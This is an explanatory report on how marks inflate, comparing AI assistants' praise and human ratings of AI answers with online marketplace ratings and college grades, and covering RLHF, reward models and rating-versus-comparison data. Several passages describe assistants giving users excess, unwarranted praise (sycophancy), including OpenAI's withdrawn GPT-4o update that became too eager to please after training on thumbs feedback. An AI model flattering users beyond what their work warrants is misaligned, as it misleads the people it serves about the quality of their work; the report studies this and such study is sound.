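# Inflation in AI assistants' praise and in human ratings of AI answers

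## What it means for praise or a rating to inflate

A mark inflates when the same quality earns a higher mark than it used to. Economists study this in online marketplaces, where average star ratings have climbed for years, and in schools and colleges, where grades have also risen. AI assistants, chat programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, have brought two more kinds of mark into wide use: the praise an assistant gives its user, and the rating a person gives an assistant's answer, often because a developer has paid for it. These marks would have inflated if an assistant now calls a business plan excellent, or a paid rater now gives an answer 5 out of 5, when the same plan or answer would have earned a lower mark three years ago.

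High scores alone do not show inflation. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) point out in *Reputation Inflation*, their study of a large online labour market, that nobody knows what the distribution of scores should look like at any one moment. If scores rise, raters may have become more satisfied, lowered their standards, or both, and only the part of the rise due to lower standards counts as inflation.

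### Inflation, leniency, compression and real improvement

Inflation is a rise over time in the marks given to work of the same quality. Leniency is giving higher marks than the work deserves, whether or not the gap grows. A teacher who has given B work an A every year since 1995 is lenient, but her grades have not inflated. Compression is the bunching of marks in a narrow part of the scale, usually the top. It describes the spread of marks, while inflation and leniency describe their level. Marks can also be high because the work is good, or rise because the work has improved.

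The invented ratings below show how easily these can be confused. In each case, raters score five answers in year 1 and five new ones in year 2, on a scale of 1 to 5. In year 2 they also rescore the year 1 answers, without knowing how old those answers are. A separate panel with a fixed standard scores the year 2 answers.

| What happened | Year 1 marks | Year 2 marks | Year 1 answers, marked again in year 2 | Panel's marks for year 2 answers |
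|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 (average 3.0) | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 (average 4.0) | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 |
| Inflation | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 (average 3.0) | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 (average 4.0) | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 |
| Steady leniency | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 (average 4.0) | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 (average 4.0) | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 |
| Compression | 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 (average 4.0) | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 (average 4.0) | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 |

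The year 2 average is 4.0 in every case. Real improvement and inflation produce identical marks in both years, so no statistic computed from those marks could separate them. Separating them requires an anchor, which is a second measure of quality, or an item that raters mark again later, that shows whether standards have moved. When raters mark the old answers again, the average is still 3.0 if quality improved, but 4.0 if marks inflated. Marking old answers again does not expose steady leniency, because a generous rater is generous both times, so detecting it requires the panel.

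Inflation also tends to compress marks once they reach the top of the scale. If raters added a point to marks of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 out of 5, the marks would become 4, 5, 5, 5 and 5. The average would rise by only 0.8, and three answers that once ranked below the best would tie with it.

Real anchors are less exact than the invented panel. Filippas and colleagues compared employers' star ratings with the written comments left beside them. Employers who called a piece of work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Using the word as an anchor assumes that it expressed about the same displeasure in both years. If written comments had also grown kinder, the comparison would understate the inflation.

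The definition of a rating scale can sometimes show whether ratings are inflated. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) asked GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to rate the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding". The model hardly ever used the bottom two grades, but they could not confidently call this bias because "outstanding" has no objective definition. They then redefined the grades by fifths, so that a 1 meant the worst 20% of the group. The model gave a 1 to 0.2% of the executives instead of 20%, which shows that its ratings were lenient.

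Leniency and compression often occur together. Golman and Bhatia (2012), in *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression*, offer a model of workplace appraisal that separates the two. A manager sees a noisy signal *y* of an employee's competence and knows that competence averages *m* across the workforce. She wants to be accurate, but she minds underrating someone more than overrating them. Her best choice is then

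rating = *m* + *k*(*y* − *m*) + *c*

Here *k*, which produces the compression, lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the signal gets noisier, because a sensible manager attributes part of any extreme performance to luck. The constant *c*, which produces the leniency, is positive and grows with her dislike of underrating. In the worked example *m* is 50, *k* is 0.64, and the manager considers underrating six times as bad as overrating, which makes *c* about 5.1. An employee whose performance looks like a 60 gets 61.5, and one who looks like a 40 gets 48.7. The 20-point gap has shrunk to 12.8, and both ratings are about five points above the manager's own best estimates. Nothing in the example changes over time, and the ratings would inflate only if *c* grew from one year to the next.

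Some researchers use "inflation" for what this report calls leniency. Golman and Bhatia use it for what *c* measures, and Denning, Nesbit and colleagues (2026), in *Easy A’s, Less Pay*, use "grade inflation" for a difference between more and less generous teachers.

An assistant's praise has no numbered scale, so measuring it takes an extra step. Praise is one form of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to please the user by agreeing, validating or flattering beyond what is warranted. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, define it as a positive evaluation of the user's attributes, performance or products. Telling users that their feelings are understandable is therefore not praise, while calling their insight brilliant is. Their method adds up the strength of the praise in a response, estimates how much praise the occasion warrants, and counts any surplus as excess:

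excess praise = max(0, observed praise − warranted praise)

The more a contribution exceeds what one would expect of that user, the more praise it warrants. "Great job" is suitable praise for a five-year-old who does a simple sum, but excessive for an engineer. One study of four assistants found excessive praise in 12.0% to 32.3% of responses. This measures leniency at one date, and determining whether praise has inflated would require the same measurement of earlier assistants.

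### How praise and ratings arise

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it using human judgements, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors as annotators, people who judge AI answers for training or evaluation. The annotators wrote sample answers, which the model learned to imitate, and then ranked competing answers that the model had produced for about 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, higher for answers that the annotators would probably prefer. Finally, the assistant answered further prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and a training algorithm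 made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

Companies still pay people for such judgements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers. AI models now supply many of the judgements too, and the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

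Ordinary users also rate answers, using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training a model on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. In April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs feedback in an update to GPT-4o, but it withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. The company also looks at thumbs feedback when it tests a new version on a small group of users before release.

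Praise is thus an output of this process and ratings are an input. Either can rise without the other, so an increase in one is poor evidence of an increase in both. If annotators kept their standards steady but consistently preferred the more flattering of two answers, praise would grow without any inflation in ratings. If they instead drifted toward scoring every kind of answer one point higher, giving 4s where they once gave 3s, the assistant would flatter no more than before, because training responds to differences between scores, which would stay the same.

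### Absolute ratings and comparisons

An absolute rating is a mark for one answer on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. A comparison is a judgement of which of two answers is better, with no mark for either. Inflation is a problem for absolute ratings. The reason is visible in the formula that developers commonly use to train reward models on comparisons, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that annotators prefer A to B = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

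The *r* values are the reward model's scores, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores appears, so the data would not change if annotators came to think better of every answer by the same amount. Comparison data therefore has no overall level that could inflate. But a comparison also does not show whether either answer was good. As Lambert notes, the preferred answer is better than the alternatives but may still be wrong.

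A reward model trained on absolute ratings learns to predict the rating itself. If raters' standards slip halfway through a project, the model learns from two standards as though they were one. Absolute ratings require raters to hold a consistent standard from item to item, and *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), an early paper on judging chatbots, gave this as a reason to prefer comparisons. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary data. Where they do, an inflated 5 out of 5 may never affect the assistant, although it would still mislead anyone who used the ratings to judge progress.

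Evidence from outside AI suggests that comparisons also give more consistent rankings than ratings do. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had experts judge 150 Chinese paintings by both methods, with the same five experts covering each category of painting. Their agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings. But the comparisons produced an order without units, and to place it on a 1-to-5 scale, the team had to use paintings that the experts had rated similarly.

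Two AI answers can also get the same rating even when annotators prefer one of them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators at a data vendor rated two answers to the same prompt from 1 to 5 and then had to say which they preferred. When the two had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Overall, though, the difference in scores correlated strongly with the strength of preference (0.90). *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found much worse agreement. Over 500 human comparisons, ratings and comparisons implied different verdicts 58% of the time. That study collected the two kinds of judgement independently and counted a tie in one against a preference in the other as a disagreement. Wang's annotators saw both answers when rating them, which probably made their ratings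 partly comparative already.

Bansal and colleagues also found that about 80% of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small assistant of that year, scored above the midpoint on a scale of 1 to 7. Human annotators gave a large share of the answers a perfect 7, whereas GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that judged the same answers, gave a 7 to fewer than 5%. The researchers took the high marks as a sign that the answers were good, but the annotators could equally have been lenient, and the study had no anchor to decide between these explanations. It also does not show a rise in marks, since all of them come from one period.

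*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of bias in AI judges, warns that comparing two answers side by side magnifies small and often unimportant differences, including differences in tone. A warmer opening line might be enough to win a comparison even if it would not raise a rating from 4 to 5.

### Who marks whom

Theories of why marks rise depend heavily on who sees a mark and who is harmed by a low one. The two AI cases differ on both points from the marketplace and the classroom, and from each other.

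| Case | Who gives the mark | Who or what receives it | Who sees it | Who is hurt by a low mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | Buyer | Seller | The seller and future buyers | The seller, who loses business; sometimes the buyer, if the seller complains or the buyer feels guilty |
| School or college | Teacher | Student | The student, the school, and later colleges and employers | The student; sometimes the teacher, if students or parents object |
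| Assistant's praise | AI assistant | The user's idea, work or ability | Usually the user alone | The user, who may be discouraged; the developer, if the user leaves or presses thumbs-down |
| Annotation | Annotator | An AI answer | The developer, and the reward model in training | No person directly |

Third parties use stars and grades to decide whom to hire or admit. They rarely see an assistant's praise, so if that praise has inflated, it mostly misleads the person who receives it. A seller can plead for a fifth star and a student can contest a C, but when an annotator gives an AI answer 2 out of 5, no person is being rated who could object.

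Thumbs feedback doesn't fit neatly into any of the four cases. A user who presses thumbs-up is rating an AI answer, as an annotator does, but that answer may have just praised the user's own work. The same difficulty can arise in paid annotation when one person both writes the prompt and judges the replies. Prompted by the researcher John Schulman, Lambert lists as an open question whether developers should give those two jobs to different people to avoid sycophancy.

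## The case that ratings rise because low marks hurt the person rated

One explanation for rising ratings is that people dislike harming those they rate. A freelancer or driver can lose work because of a low rating, so some dissatisfied customers give a high one. As high ratings become normal, a middling rating starts to look like a warning. It then does more harm to the person rated, so fewer customers are willing to give it, and the average rises again.

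Filippas and colleagues make the fullest case for this explanation, using records of more than 5 million transactions in an online labour market. Employers there hire freelancers for remote work such as programming, graphic design and data entry.

### How much ratings rose

When a job ends, the employer rates the worker from 1 to 5 stars on six qualities, including skill and communication, and the platform combines these ratings into one score. Filippas and colleagues found that the average score rose from 3.74 at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, with almost half of the increase in 2007. The share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. They write in the introduction that this took six years, but their monthly figures cover more than nine. Nearly 30% of jobs received scores of 3 or below at the start, and almost none did by the end.

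Average ratings also rose on four other marketplaces: a competing labour market, a home-sharing platform, a platform for renting out a durable asset, and a platform for local services. These increases were a few tenths of a star at most, so the main marketplace is an extreme case as well as the best documented one.

Very high ratings are common elsewhere too. The median eBay seller had 100% positive feedback, and a seller at the tenth percentile had 98.21%. On UberX, Uber's standard service, nearly 90% of Chicago trips in early 2017 earned five stars. Almost 95% of Airbnb properties had 4.5 or 5 stars, according to a figure cited in *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market* (Janssen and Ribar, 2025). Each figure describes one period, so none shows a rise.

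### Did employers become more satisfied?

Public ratings in the labour market could have risen because the work improved. To find out how much of the rise this explains, Filippas and colleagues compared public ratings with private ratings and written comments.

In April 2013 the platform began asking employers for private feedback alongside the public rating. It promised not to show the answers to workers or to other employers. The question was whether the employer would hire the same person again for a similar project. Filippas and colleagues compared the answers with the public scores that the same employers gave for the same jobs:

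| Would you hire this person again? (private) | Share of employers | Gave 4 stars or more in public | Gave more than 4.75 stars in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | over 99% | 95.7% |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 96.4% | 71.3% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 69.3% | 34.3% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 28.4% | 15.7% |

The 28.4% in the bottom row is a share of a small group and amounts to about 2% of all employers. More employers answered "probably not", and they rated more generously in public. Across both groups, unhappy employers who publicly gave at least 4 stars made up almost 8% of all employers. Happy employers almost never left a bad public score.

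This shows leniency at one point in time, but later scores give evidence of a change. In June 2014 the platform replaced the question with a private score from 0 to 10 for how likely the employer was to recommend the worker. Over the next nine months the average private score fell while the average public score rose. Relative to their starting values, the two averages moved 3.5 percentage points apart. Since the same employers gave both scores for the same jobs, a real improvement in the work should have raised both.

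Nine months is a short period, however, and employers may also have become franker in their private scores as they came to trust the platform's promise. Filippas and colleagues ran two checks, but neither rules this out. The share of employers who left private scores held steady at about 81%, and public scores did not jump when private feedback began, as they might have if employers had moved their complaints to the private form.

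The written comments cover the whole history of the platform. Filippas and colleagues took 1,492 reviews from the earliest quarter and trained a model to predict each star rating from counts of the words and short phrases in the comment. The model can then estimate the rating that an early employer would have given with a comment written in 2015.

Actual ratings rose from a quarterly average of 3.96 to 4.86, but the average predicted from the comments reached only 4.25. Warmer comments matched 0.29 stars of the 0.90-star rise. By this method, the remaining 0.61 stars, or 67.7% of the rise, were inflation. A second model, trained on 10,555 reviews from a later period, put the share at 56.6%.

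The estimate has changed between versions of the study. *Reputation in the Long-Run*, an early version by Filippas, Horton and Golden, attributes "at least 35-45%" of the rise to lower standards. Later drafts attribute more than half. The abstract of the version published in *Marketing Science* in 2022 attributes "much of" the rise to inflation and gives no percentage.

The comments may have inflated too. One employer described a freelancer's work as "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". The stronger evidence is that comments grew warmer during the same months in which private scores fell. Kinder comments would hide part of the inflation, so Filippas and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds.

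But the method could also overstate inflation. Comments are an imprecise measure of satisfaction, because people who write "good job" range from content to delighted. With such imprecise evidence, a model keeps its predictions close to the average in its training data, much as the manager in Golman and Bhatia's model keeps her ratings close to the workforce average. If employers really became more satisfied, the predictions would rise by less than their satisfaction did, and the method would count the difference as inflation. Filippas and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each level of satisfaction has its own wording. If the predictions instead captured only half of any change in satisfaction, the predicted rise of 0.29 stars would correspond to a real improvement of 0.58, and inflation's share would drop to about 36%.

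A simpler test, which needs no model, is to compare the stars given with identical comments in 2008 and 2015. Like "terrible", the earlier example, other common comments from "would not hire again" to "highly recommended" came with more stars in 2015. Better work can hardly explain why employers who called work terrible gave it a whole star more in 2015.

Private scores, the text model and the identical comments all suggest that standards fell, so inflation in this marketplace is much more certain than how much of the rise it explains. All three kinds of evidence come from the same platform. For the other four marketplaces, the researchers had only average ratings and no separate measure to check them against.

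### Why a reluctance to harm could push ratings up

The formal model in Filippas and colleagues has only two marks, good and bad. High-quality workers usually do good work, and low-quality workers usually do not. A new employer cannot tell them apart, so it sets each worker's wage by their latest mark, the only one it sees. The penalty for a bad mark, Δ*w*, is the wage after a good mark minus the wage after a bad one.

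An employer who receives good work always gives a good mark. One who receives bad work has to choose. Honesty brings a benefit *b*, which might be the satisfaction of telling the truth or a name as a reliable reviewer. It also has a cost, because part of the harm to the worker comes back to the employer as guilt, complaints or lost cooperation. If *c* is the fraction that comes back, the employer gives bad work a good mark when

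*b* ≤ *c* × Δ*w*

Employers differ in *c*, so some are honest and others are not. The penalty in turn depends on *p*, the share who are honest about bad work:

Δ*w*(*p*) = θ(1 − θ)(*q*H − *q*L)² / (*k* − *pk*²)

Here θ is the share of workers who are high quality, *q*H and *q*L are the chances that high-quality and low-quality workers do good work, and *k* is the overall chance of bad work. The market is in equilibrium when

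*p* = *F*(*b* / Δ*w*(*p*))

where *F*(*x*) is the share of employers whose *c* is below *x*. In other words, honesty stops falling when the penalty it produces leaves exactly that share of employers preferring to be honest.

Suppose, using the paper's illustrative values, that half of the workers are high quality and do good work 80% of the time, while the rest do good work 20% of the time. Half of all work is then bad, so if every employer is honest, half of the marks are good. If one piece of good work is worth 1, a worker earns 0.68 after a good mark and 0.32 after a bad one, so the penalty for a bad mark is 0.36.

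Suppose *b* is 0.09 and *c* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 (values chosen here for easy arithmetic). At a penalty of 0.36, only employers with *c* below 0.25 prefer to rate honestly. As the others begin to give bad work good marks, good marks become weaker evidence of good work, and the penalty shrinks. The share of employers who rate honestly settles at 40%. Good marks have then risen from 50% to 80% of all marks, although no worker has improved.

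The penalty also fell in this example, from 0.36 to 0.225, which fits poorly with the idea that the rise reinforces itself. Filippas and colleagues write in their introduction that inflation requires the penalty for a given low score to grow over time, but in their basic model it shrinks. This happens because a good mark loses value as more employers rate dishonestly, while a bad mark still always reflects bad work. Ratings rise only because all employers in the model start out honest and gradually become dishonest, each reconsidering after receiving bad work.

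The model therefore predicts a rapid rise that slows, and ratings in the main marketplace did rise fastest at the start. That is weak support, because any rise toward a maximum of 5 stars has to slow eventually. The model also does not explain why employers would have been honest at first, when the penalty for a bad mark was highest.

An appendix to the paper changes the model so that bad marks can become more damaging. It adds disastrous work, which only low-quality workers produce and employers always report. When employers stop marking down merely disappointing work, a larger share of the remaining bad marks comes from disasters. Suppose that low-quality workers produce a disaster 10% of the time and the other values stay the same. If all employers are honest about disappointing work, a worker with a bad mark has a 20% chance of being high quality. If only a tenth are honest, the chance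 is about 11%, and if none are, it is zero.

Even then, the harm that an employer weighs does not have to grow. It depends on the gap between a bad mark and a good one, and good marks also lose value as honesty disappears. In this example, the chance that a worker with a good mark is high quality falls from 80% to 53%, so the gap narrows from 60 percentage points to 53. The gap widens if disasters account for most of the low-quality workers' failures. If those workers did good work 60% of the time and produced disasters 35% of the time, it would grow from 24 points to 61. A self-reinforcing rise in ratings is therefore possible in this version of the model, but only under some conditions.

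On a five-star scale, four stars is a compliment when the average is 3.74 but puts a worker behind most competitors when the average is 4.85. An employer who means the same thing by four stars in both years does more harm in the second, and may switch to five to avoid it. This is the most intuitive way for the harm from a given mark to grow, and the two-mark model cannot represent it.

### What happened when private scores became public

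In March 2015 the platform announced that it would use the private scores to compute a new public score for each worker's profile. It would update the public score only after five new private scores had arrived, to make it hard for workers to tell which employer had given which score. A low private score could now damage a worker's prospects.

Filippas and colleagues point out that this allows a test of two motives. Employers who were generous only because they feared an angry worker had little new reason to raise their private scores, since the batches concealed them, but those who did not want to hurt a worker's chances had a strong new reason to do so.

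Private scores began to rise immediately. Because the new public score might have helped employers find better workers, Filippas and colleagues again compared actual scores with those predicted from written comments. The two had been close before the announcement, but afterwards only the actual scores rose. Across almost 900,000 jobs, the gap widened by 0.13 points on the 10-point scale. Among employers and workers with fewer than 25 jobs, it widened by 0.14 points when each employer was compared with their own earlier behaviour. In the researchers' preferred estimate, the effect was an immediate jump of 0.07 points followed by a further rise of 0.011 points a month. In their 2019 draft, they calculated that private scores would reach the maximum about seven years after the change if the rise continued at its current pace.

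The result supports reluctance to harm as a cause of rising ratings, but the effect was small, at 0.13 points or about 8% of the standard deviation of the gap. The public average had risen by more than a star on a much shorter scale, and the experiment cannot show that the same motive produced all of that rise. Private scores already averaged above 9 out of 10 before the change, so either most employers were very satisfied or they were lenient even when a low score would hurt nobody.

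The batches did not remove every form of pressure. Once private scores counted, workers had a reason to ask for high ones, and they could ask before the rating even if they would never learn what it was. Filippas and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also report a survey by the platform in which 20% of employers had felt pressure to leave better public feedback. Some said they feared retaliation, and others said they did not want to harm the worker. The platform also made the change for everyone at once, which left no unaffected employers for comparison.

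Evidence from other platforms is mixed. Airbnb tried revealing guests' and hosts' reviews at the same time, which prevents either side from answering a bad review with another. According to Filippas and colleagues, this reduced the share of five-star ratings by only 1.2%, so fear of a retaliatory review cannot explain most of them. But when eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers, its ratings became more informative, which suggests that retaliation had mattered there. Ratings in the labour market inflated even though it had always revealed both sides' ratings at the same time.

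Filippas and colleagues are more cautious about causes in the published abstract than in the drafts. In the 2020 draft, they call the burden of giving bad feedback the "root cause" of inflation, whereas in the abstract of the 2022 article they "consider the likely causes". INFORMS, the publisher, nevertheless states without qualification in its press release *Five-Star Rating?* (2022) that ratings inflate because raters feel pressure to leave above-average marks.

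### Where the explanation should apply

The explanation depends on three conditions. The mark must have consequences for the person rated. The rater must bear some of the harm, through sympathy or pressure. And people who read the mark must judge it against the current average. Otherwise, four stars would keep its old meaning, and giving it would do no more harm than before.

Inflation can weaken the first condition, because ratings become less useful as they bunch at the top, and a rating that nobody uses cannot hurt anyone. Filippas and colleagues found that differences between workers left 32% of the variation in scores unexplained in 2007 and 70% in 2016. Yet buyers can still use inflated ratings to tell good sellers from bad ones. In *Learning from Online Ratings* (2024), Hui, Klein and Stahl fitted a model to eBay data and estimated that buyers could identify a seller's type with over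 95% accuracy after 25 transactions, even though the ratings were biased. Such ratings would still influence buyers enough for a low one to hurt the seller.

Filippas and colleagues predict that if reluctance to harm a person drives inflation, ratings of products should inflate much less, and they cite research in which the average Amazon review became more negative over time. Wine ratings are a counterexample. Janssen and Ribar applied the same kind of text model to about 5.45 million English-language reviews on Vivino, a wine marketplace and review site. The average rating rose from 3.67 in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020, while the average predicted from the comments stayed at about 3.8. Ratings rose by 0.20 points among expert users, identified by measures such as follower count, and by 0.15 among everyone else.

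Few Vivino users probably raised their ratings to spare a winemaker, so the study weakens the case that reluctance to harm is always the reason ratings rise. It still adds to the evidence that star ratings can rise without warmer comments. However, its data include at most the 100 latest reviews of each wine, so the older reviews come disproportionately from wines that few people review. The rise is also much smaller than in the labour market, as one would expect if sympathy for workers added to some weaker and more general cause.

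Reviewers may also learn generosity from each other. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?*, a study of how reviewers change as they settle into a platform's community, finds that newcomers are less likely to inflate their ratings, reviewers in a middle phase inflate them out of reciprocity, and veterans again inflate them less. Reciprocity here means returning a favour or expecting one, which doesn't require any concern that a low mark would do harm.

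In the labour market, though, this kind of learning cannot be the whole explanation. Filippas and colleagues found that ratings from employers who were rating a worker for the first time also rose over the years, much as everyone else's did. These employers had no earlier ratings on the platform from which to learn the habit, but they could see from workers' profiles what a normal score was. This fits the condition that people judge marks against the current average. It is also possible that the kind of people who joined changed.

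Paid annotation of AI answers mostly does not meet these conditions, because a low mark usually hurts no one and no future client compares the answer's score with the scores of competing answers. If annotators' ratings rise over time, sympathy is unlikely to be the cause. A project in which annotators review other annotators' answers would be an exception, since a low mark could affect a colleague's pay or place on the project.

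An assistant's praise fits this explanation better, since a blunt verdict can hurt both the user and the developer. The prospect of that harm can make an assistant lenient, but the harm would keep growing only if the user judged each compliment against the usual one. For example, a user whose drafts an assistant has called "brilliant" all month may take "good" as criticism.

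## The case that schools and employers gain by marking generously

Generous marking can also benefit the institution that issues the marks. A college may place its graduates in better jobs if their grades are higher, and a firm may avoid quarrels if its managers rate nearly everyone well. These benefits could explain high marks even if nobody feels sorry for the people being marked. Economists have developed this explanation most fully for college grades.

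### The record on college grades

American college grades have risen for more than half a century. *Grading in American Colleges and Universities* (Rojstaczer and Healy, 2010) puts the rise at roughly 0.1 points a decade since the 1960s, on a scale where an A counts as 4 and a B as 3. A grades rose from 15% of all grades in 1940 to 45% in 2013, according to an account of Rojstaczer and Healy's later data in Hot Air's *The rise of the "gentleman’s A" and the GPA arms race* (2016).

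The rise was uneven. A grades made up about 15% of grades in 1960 and 31% in 1988, according to figures from the same researchers in the blog post *"A" is the New Average?* (2014). Yet Denning, Eide and colleagues (2022), in *Why Have College Completion Rates Increased?*, note that average grades changed little between the early 1970s and the early 1990s. *Is the Sky Falling?* (2013), an analysis of four nationally representative samples, found that grades at four-year colleges fell in the decades after 1972 while high school grades rose. The starting date may explain part of the disagreement in the literature, because a series that begins in 1972 misses the increase of the 1960s and includes two flat decades, although flat decades cannot by themselves produce a fall. The recent direction is clearer. Grade averages at four-year public and nonprofit colleges rose by more than 16% between 1990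 and 2020, according to Education Department figures in Fortune's *Harvard admits it was too easy to get A grades, vows crackdown* (2026).

Harvard College is an extreme case. Flat As, which exclude A-minuses, made up 24% of its grades in 2005, 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025, according to *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College*, a report by its dean of undergraduate education (Claybaugh, 2025). Harvard's guidelines define an A as work of "exceptional quality", and Claybaugh doubts that 60.2% of the work is exceptional, so the grading is lenient by Harvard's own definition. It is harder to say whether the whole rise is inflation, because students also reported more work outside class, up from 5.55 hours a week per course in 2015 to 6.30 in 2025.

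In a report released in October 2025, Claybaugh asked faculty to compare their grades with those of about 2015. The share of flat As fell to 53.4% that autumn term, according to Fox News, citing the student newspaper. Students can hardly have become that much weaker in a few months, which suggests that grading standards matter a great deal. But the report also recommended more seated exams, so some of the drop may reflect harder tests. In May 2026 the faculty voted to cap As.

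Denning and colleagues offer the best evidence that the same work now earns a higher grade. They first compared two national cohorts of students, due to finish high school in 1992 and 2004. Average first-year college grades rose from 2.44 to 2.65, and test scores, high school courses and family background did not explain the increase. They then examined about 412,000 students at nine large public universities. Grades there rose by 0.019 points a year during the 1990s, and by 0.014 points a year among students with the same entrance scores, home area, major and first-term courses.

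To test whether those students had learned more once they arrived, Denning and colleagues used records from a public liberal arts college where every first-year student takes common final exams. In two required science courses, the college had reused many of the exams word for word between 2001 and 2012. Among students with the same score on the same exam, course grades rose by 0.060 points with each later year of entry. Over eleven years that adds up to about 0.66 points, nearly the difference between a B and an A-minus.

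A repeated exam is a much more reliable standard for comparison than the wording of employers' comments. But the final exam counted for only 20% to 26% of the course grade, and students may have improved on the rest of the graded work. The effect was also smaller across all the college's first-year courses, where grades rose by 0.021 points a year after Denning and colleagues allowed for exam scores. Still, the study shows real inflation in at least one place, and the national figures fit the same pattern.

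Colleges stood to gain from generous marking. They generally require a grade average of about 2.0 to stay enrolled, so higher grades keep more students on course for a degree. The share of students who graduated within six years rose from 52.0% among those who entered in 1991 to 59.7% among those who entered in 2010. In the comparison of national cohorts, higher first-year grades accounted for 95% of the increase in graduation. This is a statistical association, which Denning and colleagues warn against reading as causal. They suggest that colleges under pressure to raise completion rates may have relaxed their standards because doing so costs little. Graduation rates rose most at public colleges, where governments increasingly tie funding to graduation. But grades also rose at private nonprofit colleges, so funding rules cannot fully explain the higher grades.

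Instructors also have their own reasons to mark generously. Harvard made student evaluations of courses compulsory in 2008, and Claybaugh reports that junior teachers worry that low scores will lose them jobs or tenure. Departments also compete for enrolments, which bring teaching posts. One professor called the result "a race to the bottom". In Harvard's data, however, a course's grades only weakly predict its evaluation scores, and its workload does not predict them at all, so the pressure comes largely from what faculty believe about evaluations. *Grade Inflation under the Threat of Students' Nuisance* (Franz, 2007) models a more direct pressure, in which professors raise grades to avoid students who would otherwise pester them.

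### Why a school would give weak students good grades

*A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* (Chan, Li and Suen, 2005) shows that a school can gain by marking generously even when employers are fully rational. The school knows how good this year's students are. Employers see how many As it gave, but they cannot tell whether the class was strong or the marking was easy. If they knew the marking was easy, they could discount the grades.

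Suppose a school has 100 students a year. In a strong year 60 of them are good, and in a weak year 30 are. One year in five is strong. Good students are worth 100 to an employer and mediocre students 40, and employers pay what they expect a student to be worth. The school can mark strictly, with 30 As, or easily, with 60. It counts a good student's wage twice as heavily as a mediocre student's, since successful alumni bring more donations and prestige. (The wages are chosen here for easy arithmetic.)

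In a weak year, honest marking gives 30 good students a wage of 100 and 70 mediocre students a wage of 40. With the double weight, the school's total is 8,800. The alternative is to give As to 30 of the mediocre students too. Its value depends on how far employers trust a year with 60 As:

| What employers expect in weak years | Wage for an A when the school gives 60 | School's total if it marks easily in a weak year |
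|---|---|---|
| The school is always honest | 100 | 10,600 |
| The school marks easily half the time | 80 | 8,800 |
| The school always marks easily | 76 | 8,440 |

The school would gain by cheating if employers trusted it completely, but it would do better to be honest if they expected it to cheat every time. Only the middle row is stable, because the school marks easily in half of its weak years, employers expect that rate, and neither side has a reason to change.

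The general formula for the chance that a school marks easily in a weak year is

*p* = [π / (1 − π)] × (φ*F* / φ*U*) × 1 / (*R* − 1)

up to a maximum of 1. Here π is the chance of a strong year, φ*F* and φ*U* are the shares of good students in strong and weak years, and *R* is the extra weight on good students, which must be greater than 1. The numbers above give 0.25 × 2 × 1, or one half.

The school would be better off if it could commit to marking honestly. In weak years it gains nothing on balance from easy marking. In strong years its 60 good students deserve a wage of 100 but receive only 80, because employers suspect some of the As. Mediocre students gain at the expense of good ones. In the version published in 2007, Chan and colleagues add that unreliable grades leave people less well matched to jobs.

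The formula implies that schools with a better reputation should mark more generously. If strong years came 30% of the time instead of 20%, the school would mark easily in 86% of its weak years, because employers would find a large number of As more believable. Schools also have more reason to be careful where others can tell that a grade is too high. Chan and colleagues suggest that exams establish competence more reliably in physics than in sociology, so a physics department risks more by passing off a mediocre student as a good one.

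Rojstaczer and Healy's data fit both predictions loosely. Engineering schools grade more harshly than others, and private colleges give significantly more As and Bs than equally selective public ones. But private colleges may give higher grades because families who pay high fees put more pressure on them. Neither pattern shows that employers are uncertain about the quality of a class in the way the model requires.

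One school's generosity can also encourage another's. Suppose two schools tend to have strong years at the same time, perhaps because able people are more likely to go to college when the economy is weak. If one school gives many As to a weak class while the other marks honestly, the contrast makes employers suspicious, but if both give many As, the year looks strong.

Suppose in the model that each school has a strong year half of the time, that there is an 80% chance both schools' years are alike, and that the first school marks easily in half of its weak years. When the first school marks easily in a weak year, employers on average put the chance that its class is strong at 44% if the second school is always honest, and at 58% if the second school also marks easily in half of its weak years. The first school then has more to gain from marking easily and does so more often, which in turn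 helps the second.

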